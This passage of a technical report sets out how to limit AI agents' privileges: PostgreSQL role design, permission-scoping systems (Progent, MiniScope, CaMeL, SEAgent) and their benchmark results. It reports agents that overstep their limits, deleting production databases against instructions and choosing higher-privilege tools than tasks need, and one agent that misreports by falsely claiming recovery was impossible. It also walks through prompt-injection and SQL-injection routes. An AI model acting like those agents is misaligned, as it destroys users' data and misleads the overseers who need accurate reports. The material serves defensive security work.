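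Instructions reduce the number of bad actions. Suppose they still fail in one session out of 10,000. A company that runs 20 sessions a day would wait 500 days, on average, for its first failure, and might reasonably conclude that its instructions work. A thousand such companies would together average two failures a day. The damage from each failure depends on which credentials the agent can reach, and experiments have shown that agents sometimes choose more privilege than a task needs.

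Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent, had a similar failure in 2025. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, although Lemkin had told it not to touch anything. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had enough access to delete the database. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is therefore a poor source on whether the damage can be repaired. As at PocketOS, a copy survived the deletion, but here the agent's false report could have stopped Lemkin from looking for it.

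Newer models still cause such accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. After Claude Code deleted the database of the course provider DataTalks.Club, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent.

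### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that failed and Railway for its tokens, instant deletion and backups. Many commenters on Hacker News blame Crane, who had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and kept no recent copy elsewhere. In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, genxjamerican (2026) accepts the criticism of the suppliers but objects that Crane left out one responsible party. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which puts the fault on the customer's side, although Railway also repaired its own API.

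| Failure | What PocketOS could have done | What its suppliers could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token | Checked its reach before storing it | Railway: offer tokens for single operations |
| Token within reach | Kept it out of the agent's environment | Cursor: confine the agent to the task's files |
| Test mixed with production | Used separate accounts | Railway: refuse deletions that cross environments |
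| Instant deletion | Nothing within Railway's API | Railway: delay it; Cursor: block it until the user approves |
| Backups lost with the data | Kept a daily copy elsewhere | Railway: store them apart from the volume |

The critics are right that PocketOS could have prevented the disaster on its own, since a daily copy with another provider would have reduced it to an inconvenience. Crane's defence is that nobody at the company knew what the token could do. That explains the mistake, but the company should still have checked before storing the token.

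Railway still bears a large share of the responsibility. Its dashboard already delayed deletions because people delete things by accident, and it extended that delay to the API within about a week, so the fix can't have been very hard. A safer default at Railway protects all of its three million users, including those who never read the documentation, whereas a customer who protects a token helps only one company. Cursor's responsibility depends mostly on whether plan mode was on. If it was, PocketOS had relied on an advertised restriction that should have stopped the request before it reached Railway.

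## A worked design with separate database roles

PocketOS did not know what its domain token could do. With a PostgreSQL database, a company can list everything a login can do before giving its password to a program. The hypothetical company with the staff assistant can use these lists to compare one shared login with several narrow ones.

Suppose the assistant's data is in six tables. `users` lists the employees and their groups, `messages` holds their conversations, and `search_log` records what they searched for. `prompts` holds every version of the system prompt, `chunks` is the knowledge base, and `audit_log` records changes to the other tables. A program can select (read), insert (add), update (change) or delete rows in a table.

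### Counting a login's reach

A simple measure of a login's reach is the number of table-action pairs it holds, such as "select messages" or "update prompts". At first, every part of the platform connects under one shared role that can do everything, so its reach is

6 tables × 4 actions = 24 pairs.

Some pairs are more dangerous than others. Selecting from `messages` exposes every conversation, while inserting into `search_log` mostly lets someone add junk. Counting the pairs is still a quick way to compare designs and notice when a role has gained privileges.

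The count of 24 is too low for many real shared roles, because developers often write `GRANT ALL`. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 17 manual, this covers eight privileges per table, which makes 48 in total. The extra privileges include `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, and `TRIGGER`, which lets a role attach code that runs whenever the table changes. If the shared role also created the tables, it owns them and can drop them, and an administrator can't revoke that right without changing the owner.

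### Six roles instead of one

The company replaces the shared role with six logins, each with its own password:

| Role | Permitted actions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| `application` | Select `users`; select and insert `messages`; insert `search_log` | 4 |
| `prompt_reader` | Select `prompts` | 1 |
| `prompt_publisher` | Select and insert `prompts` | 2 |
| `retriever` | Select `chunks`, limited by row | 1 |
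| `ingester` | Select, insert and delete `chunks` | 3 |
| `auditor` | Select `audit_log` | 1 |

Seen by table, the same permissions form this matrix:

| Table | Select | Insert | Update | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `users` | `application` | – | – | – |
| `messages` | `application` | `application` | – | – |
| `search_log` | – | `application` | – | – |
| `prompts` | `prompt_reader`, `prompt_publisher` | `prompt_publisher` | – | – |
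| `chunks` | `retriever`, `ingester` | `ingester` | – | `ingester` |
| `audit_log` | `auditor` | – | – | – |

Fourteen of the 24 cells, including every update cell, are empty because none of the six roles can perform those actions. The publisher adds each new prompt as a new row, so the old versions remain. When a document changes, the ingester deletes its chunks and inserts new ones.

Some of the empty cells represent jobs that somebody will eventually have to do. The company has to add new employees to `users`, delete conversations it no longer needs, and perhaps study the search log. These jobs run only occasionally, so each can have its own role instead of adding permissions to the one that the chat application uses all day.

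The SQL is short:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON users TO application;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON messages TO application;
GRANT INSERT ON search_log TO application;
GRANT SELECT ON prompts TO prompt_reader;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON prompts TO prompt_publisher;
GRANT SELECT ON chunks TO retriever;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, DELETE ON chunks TO ingester;
GRANT SELECT ON audit_log TO auditor;
```

By default, a new PostgreSQL role has no access to tables that other roles own, so the company doesn't have to write rules to deny access. A separate role, `platform_owner`, owns the tables, and the company uses that role only to change the tables' structure.

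A grant can also cover only certain columns. The company could let `application` insert only the employee and the search text into `search_log`, and PostgreSQL would fill in the time. An attacker using that role could then add false searches but not backdate them.

A role that can only insert may break ordinary code. Many database libraries read back the new row's number after an insert, which requires permission to select. Rasheed's change to PostgreSQL's documentation, *pgsql*, clarifies that every insert with an `ON CONFLICT` clause, which handles duplicates, also needs permission to select the columns it checks. Version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released in November, makes such inserts more attractive by adding "get or create" behaviour. A developer who sees permission errors may be tempted to grant select on the whole log, even though a plain insert would have worked.

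### Limiting chunks by row

To limit the retriever to chunks that the person asking may read, the company uses the same method as for the airline's bookings. The search program stores the signed-in employee's groups in a setting, and a row policy compares them with each chunk's `readers` column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_permitted ON chunks FOR SELECT TO retriever
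  USING (readers && string_to_array(
           current_setting('app.groups', true), ','));

CREATE POLICY ingest ON chunks TO ingester
  USING (true) WITH CHECK (true);
```

The first policy shows a chunk if the employee belongs to at least one group on its list of readers. If the program doesn't store any groups, the search finds nothing, which is the safer failure. The ingester needs a policy too, because once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL hides every row from a role that no policy covers.

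### Recording changes without letting the roles edit the record

The publisher's changes must appear in `audit_log`, but the publisher must not write there directly, or it could add false entries. PostgreSQL can solve this with a trigger, which automatically runs a function when a table changes. A function normally runs with its caller's privileges, but one marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* explains.

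The company therefore creates a role called `audit_writer`, which can insert into `audit_log` but cannot log in, and makes it the owner of the function. In this example, all the tables are in `platform`, a schema (a named group of tables) that every role may use.

```sql
BEGIN;
CREATE ROLE audit_writer NOLOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA platform TO audit_writer;
GRANT INSERT ON audit_log TO audit_writer;

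CREATE FUNCTION record_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = platform, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO audit_log (login, table_name, action, old_row)
  VALUES (session_user, TG_TABLE_NAME, TG_OP, to_jsonb(OLD));
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

ALTER FUNCTION record_change() OWNER TO audit_writer;
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION record_change() FROM PUBLIC;

CREATE TRIGGER audit_prompts
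  AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON prompts
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION record_change();
COMMIT;
```

A database administrator runs this once and adds a similar trigger to `chunks`. When the publisher inserts a prompt, the function records the login, the table and the action. It also saves the old contents of any changed or deleted row, so the company can restore a deleted chunk. But this also lets the auditor read text from restricted documents.

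Three details keep the function from becoming a new weakness. `search_path` sets where PostgreSQL looks for `audit_log`. Without it, an attacker could create a temporary table with the same name and send the entries there. The `REVOKE` line is necessary because, by default, every role can execute new functions and create temporary tables. An attacker could otherwise attach `record_change` to their own temporary table and fill the audit log with misleading entries. The transaction ensures that the function is never available without these protections.

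The function records `session_user`, the role that logged in, because the current user inside it is always `audit_writer`. Recording `session_user` also avoids a problem in versions before 18. According to Postgres Pro's *Release 18*, a trigger that ran after a change in those versions used whichever role was active when the trigger ran, which could differ from the role that had made the change.

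The audit log's triggers don't run when somebody reads a table, so a thief could copy every message without leaving an entry. They also don't record refused commands, which may be the best sign of an attack. The chat application never needs to update `prompts`, so a single "permission denied" error for that table deserves an alert. PostgreSQL writes such errors to its server log, which the company should copy to another machine. It should also copy `audit_log`, because the table's owner and the database's administrators can still change it.

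Cloud services may not record reads by default either. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* tells customers to turn on its data access logs, which record each read and write an agent makes. Google Cloud also recommends that applications log the exact command the model wrote and the ID of the user who made the request.

### Replaying an injection through the search log

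Suppose the search log has the flaw that CodeWall reported in McKinsey's Lilli, and the database connector lets an injected fragment run a separate command. Under the shared role, the attacker can use all 24 pairs. They can rewrite the system prompt with one command and delete the audit entry for that change with another.

With the new roles, the injected command runs as `application`, which has four pairs. An attempt to change the prompt now fails:

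```sql
UPDATE prompts SET body = 'new instructions';
-- ERROR:  permission denied for table prompts
```

The attacker can't read or alter the knowledge base either, but can still read every conversation and the list of employees. If an organisation's staff paste client documents into the assistant, the exposure of those conversations could be the worst part of the incident, and cutting the count from 24 to 4 doesn't prevent it.

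The attacker can also insert messages. If the application loads earlier messages when an employee resumes a conversation, an inserted message could contain instructions for the model.

To protect the messages, the company can create a seventh role, `search_logger`, which can only insert into `search_log`, and remove that permission from `application`. The injected command then exposes one pair:

| Role behind the search log | Pairs exposed | Prompts and chunks | Messages |
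|---|---|---|---|
| Shared role | 24 | Readable and changeable | Readable and changeable |
| `application` | 4 | Protected | Readable; attacker can add more |
| `search_logger` | 1 | Protected | Protected |

Google Cloud recommends the same split, with two service accounts for an agent that needs to read data and write to a log. That way, the account with access to sensitive data isn't also used for routine work.

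Even `search_logger` can do a few things the count leaves out. It can look up table names, create temporary tables, and run slow queries that delay other users. PostgreSQL typically doesn't treat it as a security vulnerability when a logged-in user overloads the server with valid SQL, so the company has to set its own limits on query time.

### Replaying a hijacked assistant

Suppose an employee asks about leave, the assistant retrieves a document containing hostile instructions, and the model follows them. The model's only database tool is a search that runs a fixed query as `retriever`. The application sets the employee's groups without involving the model.

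The model can search for something the employee never asked about, such as a restructuring plan, but the row policy limits the results to what that employee may read. The model can't change a prompt or a chunk because the tool has no command for it and the role lacks the privilege. The model can still give a false answer. If another tool lets it send data out, it can also leak text the employee was allowed to see, as in EchoLeak.

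This protection disappears if the company gives the model a tool that runs any SQL. The row policy relies on a setting that any session can change, so a tricked model could add the personnel directors' group to the list and read that group's documents. Google Cloud therefore recommends narrow tools like the one in the airline example, and warns that telling the agent to follow the access rules is usually not enough.

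An attacker who takes over the chat server, and not just the model, gets all three passwords stored there, for `application`, `prompt_reader` and `retriever`. These roles cover 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 pairs. Moving search logging to `search_logger` wouldn't reduce that total, because the server would need that password too. The attacker can also set any groups, so the row policy no longer protects any chunks.

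The database still blocks changes to the stored prompts, but this barely helps while the attacker controls the server, because they can have it ignore those prompts and send the model different instructions. The restriction helps once the company rebuilds the server and replaces its passwords, because the assistant then loads the original prompt. With the shared role, a hostile prompt could have survived the rebuild.

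### Replaying a stolen ingestion credential

The ingester has only three pairs, but anyone who stole its credentials could read every restricted document, delete the leave policy and insert a false one. They could not read or change conversations or system prompts.

The ingester needs to select because PostgreSQL requires that privilege for any delete that specifies which rows to remove. It doesn't need to see the text, however:

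```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON chunks FROM ingester;
GRANT SELECT (document_id, source) ON chunks TO ingester;
```

The ingester can still find and delete the chunks of an outdated document, but a thief can no longer read them. Removing select altogether would be a mistake. The ingester could no longer delete a specific document, but it could still delete everything, because a command that deletes every row has no condition to check.

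The company can also limit what a thief could add or delete. As with the separate accounts for each source in the poisoning experiments, each importer gets its own login, which belongs to `ingester`. The policy then compares each chunk's source with the current role:

```sql
DROP POLICY ingest ON chunks;
CREATE POLICY ingest_own_source ON chunks TO ingester
  USING (source = current_user)
  WITH CHECK (source = current_user);
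```

If 3,000 of the company's 100,000 chunks come from support tickets, a thief with the ticket importer's password can delete those 3,000 but not the other 97,000, and can't insert a chunk labelled as personnel policy. The number of table-action pairs hasn't changed, so it doesn't reflect this improvement, which matters a good deal here.

A PostgreSQL flaw fixed in November 2026 could have weakened this policy. According to PostgreSQL, the flaw allowed an insert with `ON CONFLICT` to read rows despite row-level security. A company that relies on row policies therefore has to keep its database up to date.

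### What can undo the separation

A company can write exactly these grants and still have a chat application that can change prompts.

The most common cause is probably ownership. Many web frameworks use the application's own login to create and alter tables at startup. That login then owns the tables and can do anything to them, regardless of what the matrix allows. Making another role a member of the owning role also has much the same effect as granting it the right to drop the tables, according to the PostgreSQL documentation.

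The owner can turn on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` so that the row policies apply to it too. This helps against programming mistakes, but an attacker using the owner's login can turn the setting off. The application therefore needs a login that owns nothing, and table changes should run as a separate step under `platform_owner`.

PostgreSQL also has built-in roles that override the matrix. According to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, `pg_read_all_data` acts as if it had select on every table, and `pg_write_all_data` as if it had insert, update and delete. On this platform they cover 6 and 18 pairs, so an administrator who grants both to `application` recreates the shared role with two commands. Row policies still apply to these two roles. Members of another built-in role, `pg_execute_server_program`, can run programs on the database server and could use them to gain full control of it.

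`SECURITY DEFINER` functions can also give a role powers that don't appear in its grants. For example, a developer might build a page for editing prompts and write a function, `save_prompt`, that runs with the table owner's privileges. If the developer grants it to the publisher but forgets that every role can execute it by default, an attacker who can inject SQL as `application` can call it too. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends revoking that default, setting a safe `search_path`, and preventing untrusted roles from creating objects in any of the database's schemas.

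That last restriction protects other database users as well as these functions. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* says that functions, triggers and row policies let users "Trojan horse" one another. If `application` could create functions, an attacker might write one with a familiar name and wait for an administrator to run it.

Switching roles is a subtler problem. To save connections, a developer might create one login, `web`, make it a member of all six roles, and have the application switch to the right one before each task. The code looks carefully divided, but an injected command can switch as well:

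```sql
SET ROLE prompt_publisher;
INSERT INTO prompts (name, body) VALUES ('assistant', 'new instructions');
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Role Membership*, a login can switch to any role it belongs to, directly or through other roles, unless an administrator granted the membership with that option turned off. Even with that option off, members normally inherit their roles' privileges without switching. Any user can also return to the original login with `RESET ROLE`, according to Crunchy Data's reference for the command. A program that starts with a powerful login and switches to a weaker role is therefore protected against accidents but not against injected SQL.

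Separate logins solve this only if their passwords are kept in separate places. If one server process holds all six passwords, whoever controls that process has all ten pairs in the matrix, which is fewer than 24 but includes adding prompts and deleting chunks. The publisher and the ingester should run as separate programs, on machines that the chat server cannot log in to.

### Separate roles, databases or servers

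All six roles depend on one PostgreSQL server to enforce their limits, and that server has flaws. PostgreSQL fixed 28 security vulnerabilities in August (PostgreSQL, 2026) and another 52 in November (PostgreSQL, 2026). More than 20 of the 52 might have let a user with few privileges run their own code inside the server, though some also required an optional extension or particular rights. Such code can bypass grants and row policies altogether.

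PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* credit several people who work with AI tools, including one who collaborated with Claude, for reporting such flaws. Attackers can use similar tools, so companies may have less time to install each update. Version 14 received its last fixes in November.

The company could instead put the prompts in a separate database or on a separate server, or ship them with the application's code:

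| Arrangement | If someone injects SQL through the search log | If someone takes over the database server | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Prompts are safe if the grants are right | All six tables are exposed | More passwords and connections |
| Separate databases on one server | Prompts are also out of the connection's reach | All databases are exposed | Queries can't easily combine data |
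| Separate servers | Same as separate databases | The other server is safe at first | Another server to pay for, update and back up |
| Prompts in the code | There is no prompts table to change | Prompts are safe | Every edit needs a software release |

Separate databases add only limited protection. A connection can use only one database at a time, so an injected command in the chat database can't access the prompts table in another database just by naming it. But PostgreSQL's *Overview* explains that databases on the same server share their roles, and that by default every user can connect to every database. An administrator can also install extensions that allow access from one database to another.

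The databases also share one log of changes, so the company can only rewind them together. If a thief poisons the knowledge base and the company rewinds the server to the previous day, it also loses a day of conversations. To keep those conversations, it has to restore the earlier copy on a spare machine and move only the chunks back. PostgreSQL's advice is to use separate databases for unrelated projects, and one database with separate schemas for projects that share data. The staff assistant fits the second case because most of its parts work on the same conversations.

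Keeping the prompts on a separate server protects them if an attacker exploits a database flaw through the search log. It helps less if the attacker takes over the chat server, because that server holds a `prompt_reader` password for the second database server and the attacker could try the same flaw there. The company also has to install every update twice. Pogorelec (2026), in *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14*, reports that the November update also requires some companies to rebuild indexes.

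Shipping prompts with the code removes the prompts table and two of the six roles. This suits a company that edits its prompt once a month and already reviews its code. It works less well if personnel staff adjust the wording every week, because a programmer would have to release each change, including urgent ones. The prompts are also only as safe as the release process, which is where the intruder got into Amazon Q.

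Separate roles are the best place to start because they add so little overhead. They mainly require more connections, since a program can't safely reuse a connection under a different role. If four copies of the chat server each keep ten connections open for each of three roles, they use 120, which is above PostgreSQL's usual default limit of 100. With one shared role they would use 40. Most companies can fix this by keeping fewer connections open for the roles that do little work. A second server becomes worthwhile when many unrelated applications use the same database, because every extra login gives an attacker another chance to exploit a flaw.

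### Testing that forbidden actions fail

A company usually notices a missing permission quickly because something stops working, but an extra permission causes no errors, so somebody has to look for it.

Six roles and 24 pairs make 144 combinations. The database should allow 12 of them and reject the other 132. A script can test this on a copy of the database by logging in under each role, trying each action inside a transaction, and rolling it back afterwards. The script should use the real logins, because switching to a role from a more powerful session might miss a setting or membership that applies at login.

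The script has to check why an action failed. A misspelt table name also produces an error, and a careless test would count it as a successful refusal. PostgreSQL gives refusals for lack of privilege their own error code, 42501, so the script can require that code. Row policies need different tests because they usually hide rows without an error:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `retriever` searches with no groups set | No rows |
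| `retriever` searches with an engineer's groups | No restructuring plan |
| The ticket importer deletes personnel policies | Zero rows deleted |
| The ticket importer inserts a chunk labelled as policy | Error from the row policy |
| `application` switches to `prompt_publisher` | Permission denied |
| `application` calls `save_prompt` | Permission denied |
| `application` creates a function or empties a table | Permission denied |

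Tests on a copy don't prove that the live database has the same grants. For that, the company can ask the live database directly, without attempting any changes:

```sql
SELECT has_table_privilege('application', 'prompts', 'UPDATE');
-- f
```

The result, `f` for false, accounts for inherited privileges, but not for what the role could do by switching roles or calling a `SECURITY DEFINER` function. The company should therefore run this check on the live system every day and the full set of tests before each release. AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter, and warns against widening them after an access error without finding out whether the access was legitimate. A careless grant could stay in place for three months between quarterly reviews, but the automated check could find it by the next morning.

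The tests can also be wrong, so before relying on them, a developer can grant `application` permission to update `prompts` on the copy and run the script again. Exactly one of the 132 forbidden actions should now succeed, and the script should report it.

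## Experiments that fit an agent's privileges to its task

The database roles in the worked design do not change with the task, so an agent can still misuse a permission that it needs only for other tasks. Suppose the company adds an accounts agent that pays 300 suppliers. Its role has to let it pay all of them, in amounts up to the largest bill. When a clerk asks it to pay one small invoice, that invoice may contain hostile text, which the agent would read while it has permission to make any of those payments.

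In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that an agent's permissions should change with each task, because no attack can misuse a credential the agent doesn't hold. Noyan proposes combining an upper limit for the agent's role with a program that classifies the task and a list of forbidden combinations.

### Paying one invoice under Progent

Developers usually build agents with ready-made frameworks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common ones and found that by default they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call, so an agent with a payment tool can pay anyone.

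*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds this check by placing a program between the agent and its tools. The program compares every call with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the call's arguments, the values that the model fills in. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4417 from Harlow Paper, for £1,840. In simplified notation, the rules could be:

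```
allow read_invoice when { number == "4417" }
allow get_supplier when { name == "Harlow Paper" }
allow send_payment when { invoice == "4417" and account == "HP-0731"
                          and amount <= 1840 }
```

| Call the model attempts | Progent's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4417 | Allow | Matches the first rule |
| Pay £1,840 to HP-0731 | Allow | Matches the third rule |
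| Pay £1,840 to another account | Block | Wrong account |
| Pay £9,000 to HP-0731 | Block | Amount too high |
| Add a new supplier | Block | No rule for this tool |
| Pay £1,840 to HP-0731 again | Allow | Progent checks each call separately |

When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the task, so the agent can still make the legitimate payment. These conditions cover only the current call, not earlier ones, which leaves the gap shown in the last row. The payment service itself should therefore reject a second payment for the same invoice.

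### When a model writes the rules

Writing new rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent uses a language model to write them. Progent first gives the model only the list of tools and the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is harmless. These don't include Harlow Paper's account number, so the rules may have to change as the agent gathers more information.

After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If they do, the model drafts new rules with the result in view, and at this point hostile text can influence it. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can settle whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only when

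A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Depending on the settings, a person decides, or Progent accepts or refuses expansions automatically.

The solver can check whether permissions have grown, but not whether they are right. Suppose the first rules let the agent pay invoice 4417 to any account, and the invoice contains a false notice that Harlow Paper has changed banks. A model misled by the notice could narrow the rule to the attacker's account. Progent would apply the new rule without human approval because it allows fewer calls. It would be safer for the payment tool to look up the supplier's account, so that the model can't set it, just as it can't set the passenger's identifier in the airline example.

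In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised an earlier version of Progent because people make mistakes when writing rules by hand and because hostile text could lead the model to loosen its own rules. Progent's May 2026 revision uses the solver to address the second criticism, at least for changes that add permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was both the agent and the rule writer.

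| Test and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first rules never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, careful human approval | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

The researchers report that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The 1.0% result is impressive because Progent accepted every expansion in that test. But this also means that the solver blocked nothing, so the result mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules. The 0% result is less informative because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would reject any malicious recipient.

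The same rules help less when the agent's model is already hard to trick. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that people wrote with more knowledge of the tools stopped these attacks too.

Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered a travel agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Because the task was to book a hotel, no permission rule could have distinguished the bad booking from a good one. Progent also can't stop an agent from giving a false answer, since that requires no tool call.

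### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

In *MiniScope* (December 2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues object to rules that only a security expert can write and to defences that rely on a model's judgement. Their system instead uses the permissions that online services already define. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. Each OAuth permission is called a scope, and a broad scope can include several narrower ones.

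MiniScope determines which scopes include others, then searches for the set that covers the task with the lowest total weight. Someone has to assign each scope a weight that reflects how much power it carries. Suppose reading invoices has a weight of 1, making payments has a weight of 3, and a scope for the whole finance system has a weight of 10. The invoice task needs the first two, which total 4, so MiniScope would select them over the broad scope.

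This method can't be more precise than the services' own scopes. If the finance system has one scope for making payments, MiniScope can grant or withhold it, but it can't limit the agent to paying invoice 4417. A company could use MiniScope to choose the credential and rules like Progent's to restrict each call.

There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the agent can find the amount due either in the finance system or in the clerk's mailbox. It then needs permission to read either all invoices or all mail. Neither permission includes the other, and a narrower version of either wouldn't be enough, so both choices are minimal. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's cost model settles such cases, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. The costs in that model determine whether the agent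 reads the company's invoices or the clerk's mail, so somebody who understands both should set them.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Supabase suggests using CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, to keep untrusted data away from the model that controls the tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, the first of CaMeL's two models receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software runs the plan and calls the tools, while the second model extracts values from untrusted text.

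For the invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
invoice  = read_invoice("4417")
amount   = extract(invoice, "total due")
supplier = get_supplier("Harlow Paper")
send_payment("4417", supplier.account, amount)
```

Hostile text in the invoice can't add a fifth line, but it could still make the second model extract the wrong amount. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these labels before each tool call. A policy for payments could require the account number to come from the supplier register and block any payment above the amount the clerk gave.

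*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in CaMeL, found in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message, and CaMeL gave the attacker access instead. Source labels alone can't prevent this, because the owner told the agent to take the ID from that message. A policy could compare the ID with a list of approved visitors, but someone would have to keep that list up to date.

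*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain their models, because its protection is outside the model. The paper also warns that plans written in Python are hard to analyse in advance, since an error can change which steps the program runs. Shi and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that developers have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL and that it affects how many tasks the agent completes.

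Some tasks are also hard to plan before the agent has read anything. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in a colleague's email. Progent can request more permissions once the agent has read the email, whereas a CaMeL plan based only on the user's instruction couldn't specify the steps.

### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

Ji and colleagues published a defence called SEAgent in January 2026. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and individual programs can't override it. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, whether its output contains personal data, and whether the output can be trusted. Agents and knowledge bases get simpler labels.

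While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and knowledge bases. Before each tool call, it checks this graph for forbidden paths. One policy denies any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside text to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another denies paths from an untrusted agent to any tool above low sensitivity, even when the request passes through a trusted agent. This second policy addresses the confused deputy problem that the default AgentCore role created. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any action that no policy mentions.

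On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence and 0% with SEAgent. The researchers also tested SEAgent on InjecAgent, a larger set of simulated attacks. When they planted instructions in text that the agent retrieved from a knowledge base, 50% to 80% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the kind of harm, and none succeeded with SEAgent.

They measured performance on ordinary tasks separately, using a set of tasks called API-Bank. The table shows the share of tool calls that were correct. IsolateGPT is an earlier system that isolates each tool and gives it its own model.

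| Tools needed for the task | No defence | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 37.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 37.3% |

SEAgent wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks, both because the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. When the researchers turned on SEAgent's memory for longer conversations, correct calls on two-tool tasks fell to 50.0%, from 74.4% without SEAgent, though results improved for the other two groups of tasks.

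The separate tests don't measure how much useful work an agent can still do on the tasks that attackers target, which is the hardest question. Suppose Harlow Paper's invoice arrives by email. Email is unchecked outside text, and sending money is highly sensitive, so SEAgent's first policy would block the clerk's legitimate payment along with a fraudulent one. With a rule this broad, 0% of banking attacks should succeed. The company could set SEAgent to ask the clerk instead of refusing, but the result would then depend on the clerk's answer.

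The labels matter as much as the policies. OpenAI's o1 model proposed labels for 80 InjecAgent tools, and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers mostly agreed with o1, but less often on sensitivity. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, whereas the reviewers chose moderate because it could lead to phishing sites. With o1's label, the first policy would not have applied to that tool.

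| System | Who decides what the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules for each task; the company can add fixed rules that override them |
| MiniScope | An algorithm chooses scopes, using costs that someone has set |
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan; the operator's policies check each call |
| SEAgent | Experts write the policies; a model proposes labels and people correct them |

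### Agents that choose too much privilege

Agents can exceed their tasks even when nobody tricks them, contrary to what Ji and colleagues assume. The PocketOS deletion is one example, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) reports many more from tests of 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios that contained no attack.

Each scenario offered six tools, any one of which could complete the task. Three had low privilege and three had more than the task required. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student on a biology course. The agent can submit the request through the student's adviser, or use an administrator's tool that skips all the checks. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a server being briefly unavailable, but a second call would have succeeded.

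Yang and colleagues counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three of the others. The overall rates here are calculated from their breakdown by risk type.

| Model | All scenarios | Scenarios about administrator powers | Scenarios about affecting more users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 83% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 73% | 28% |
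| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 42% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 37% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 1% |

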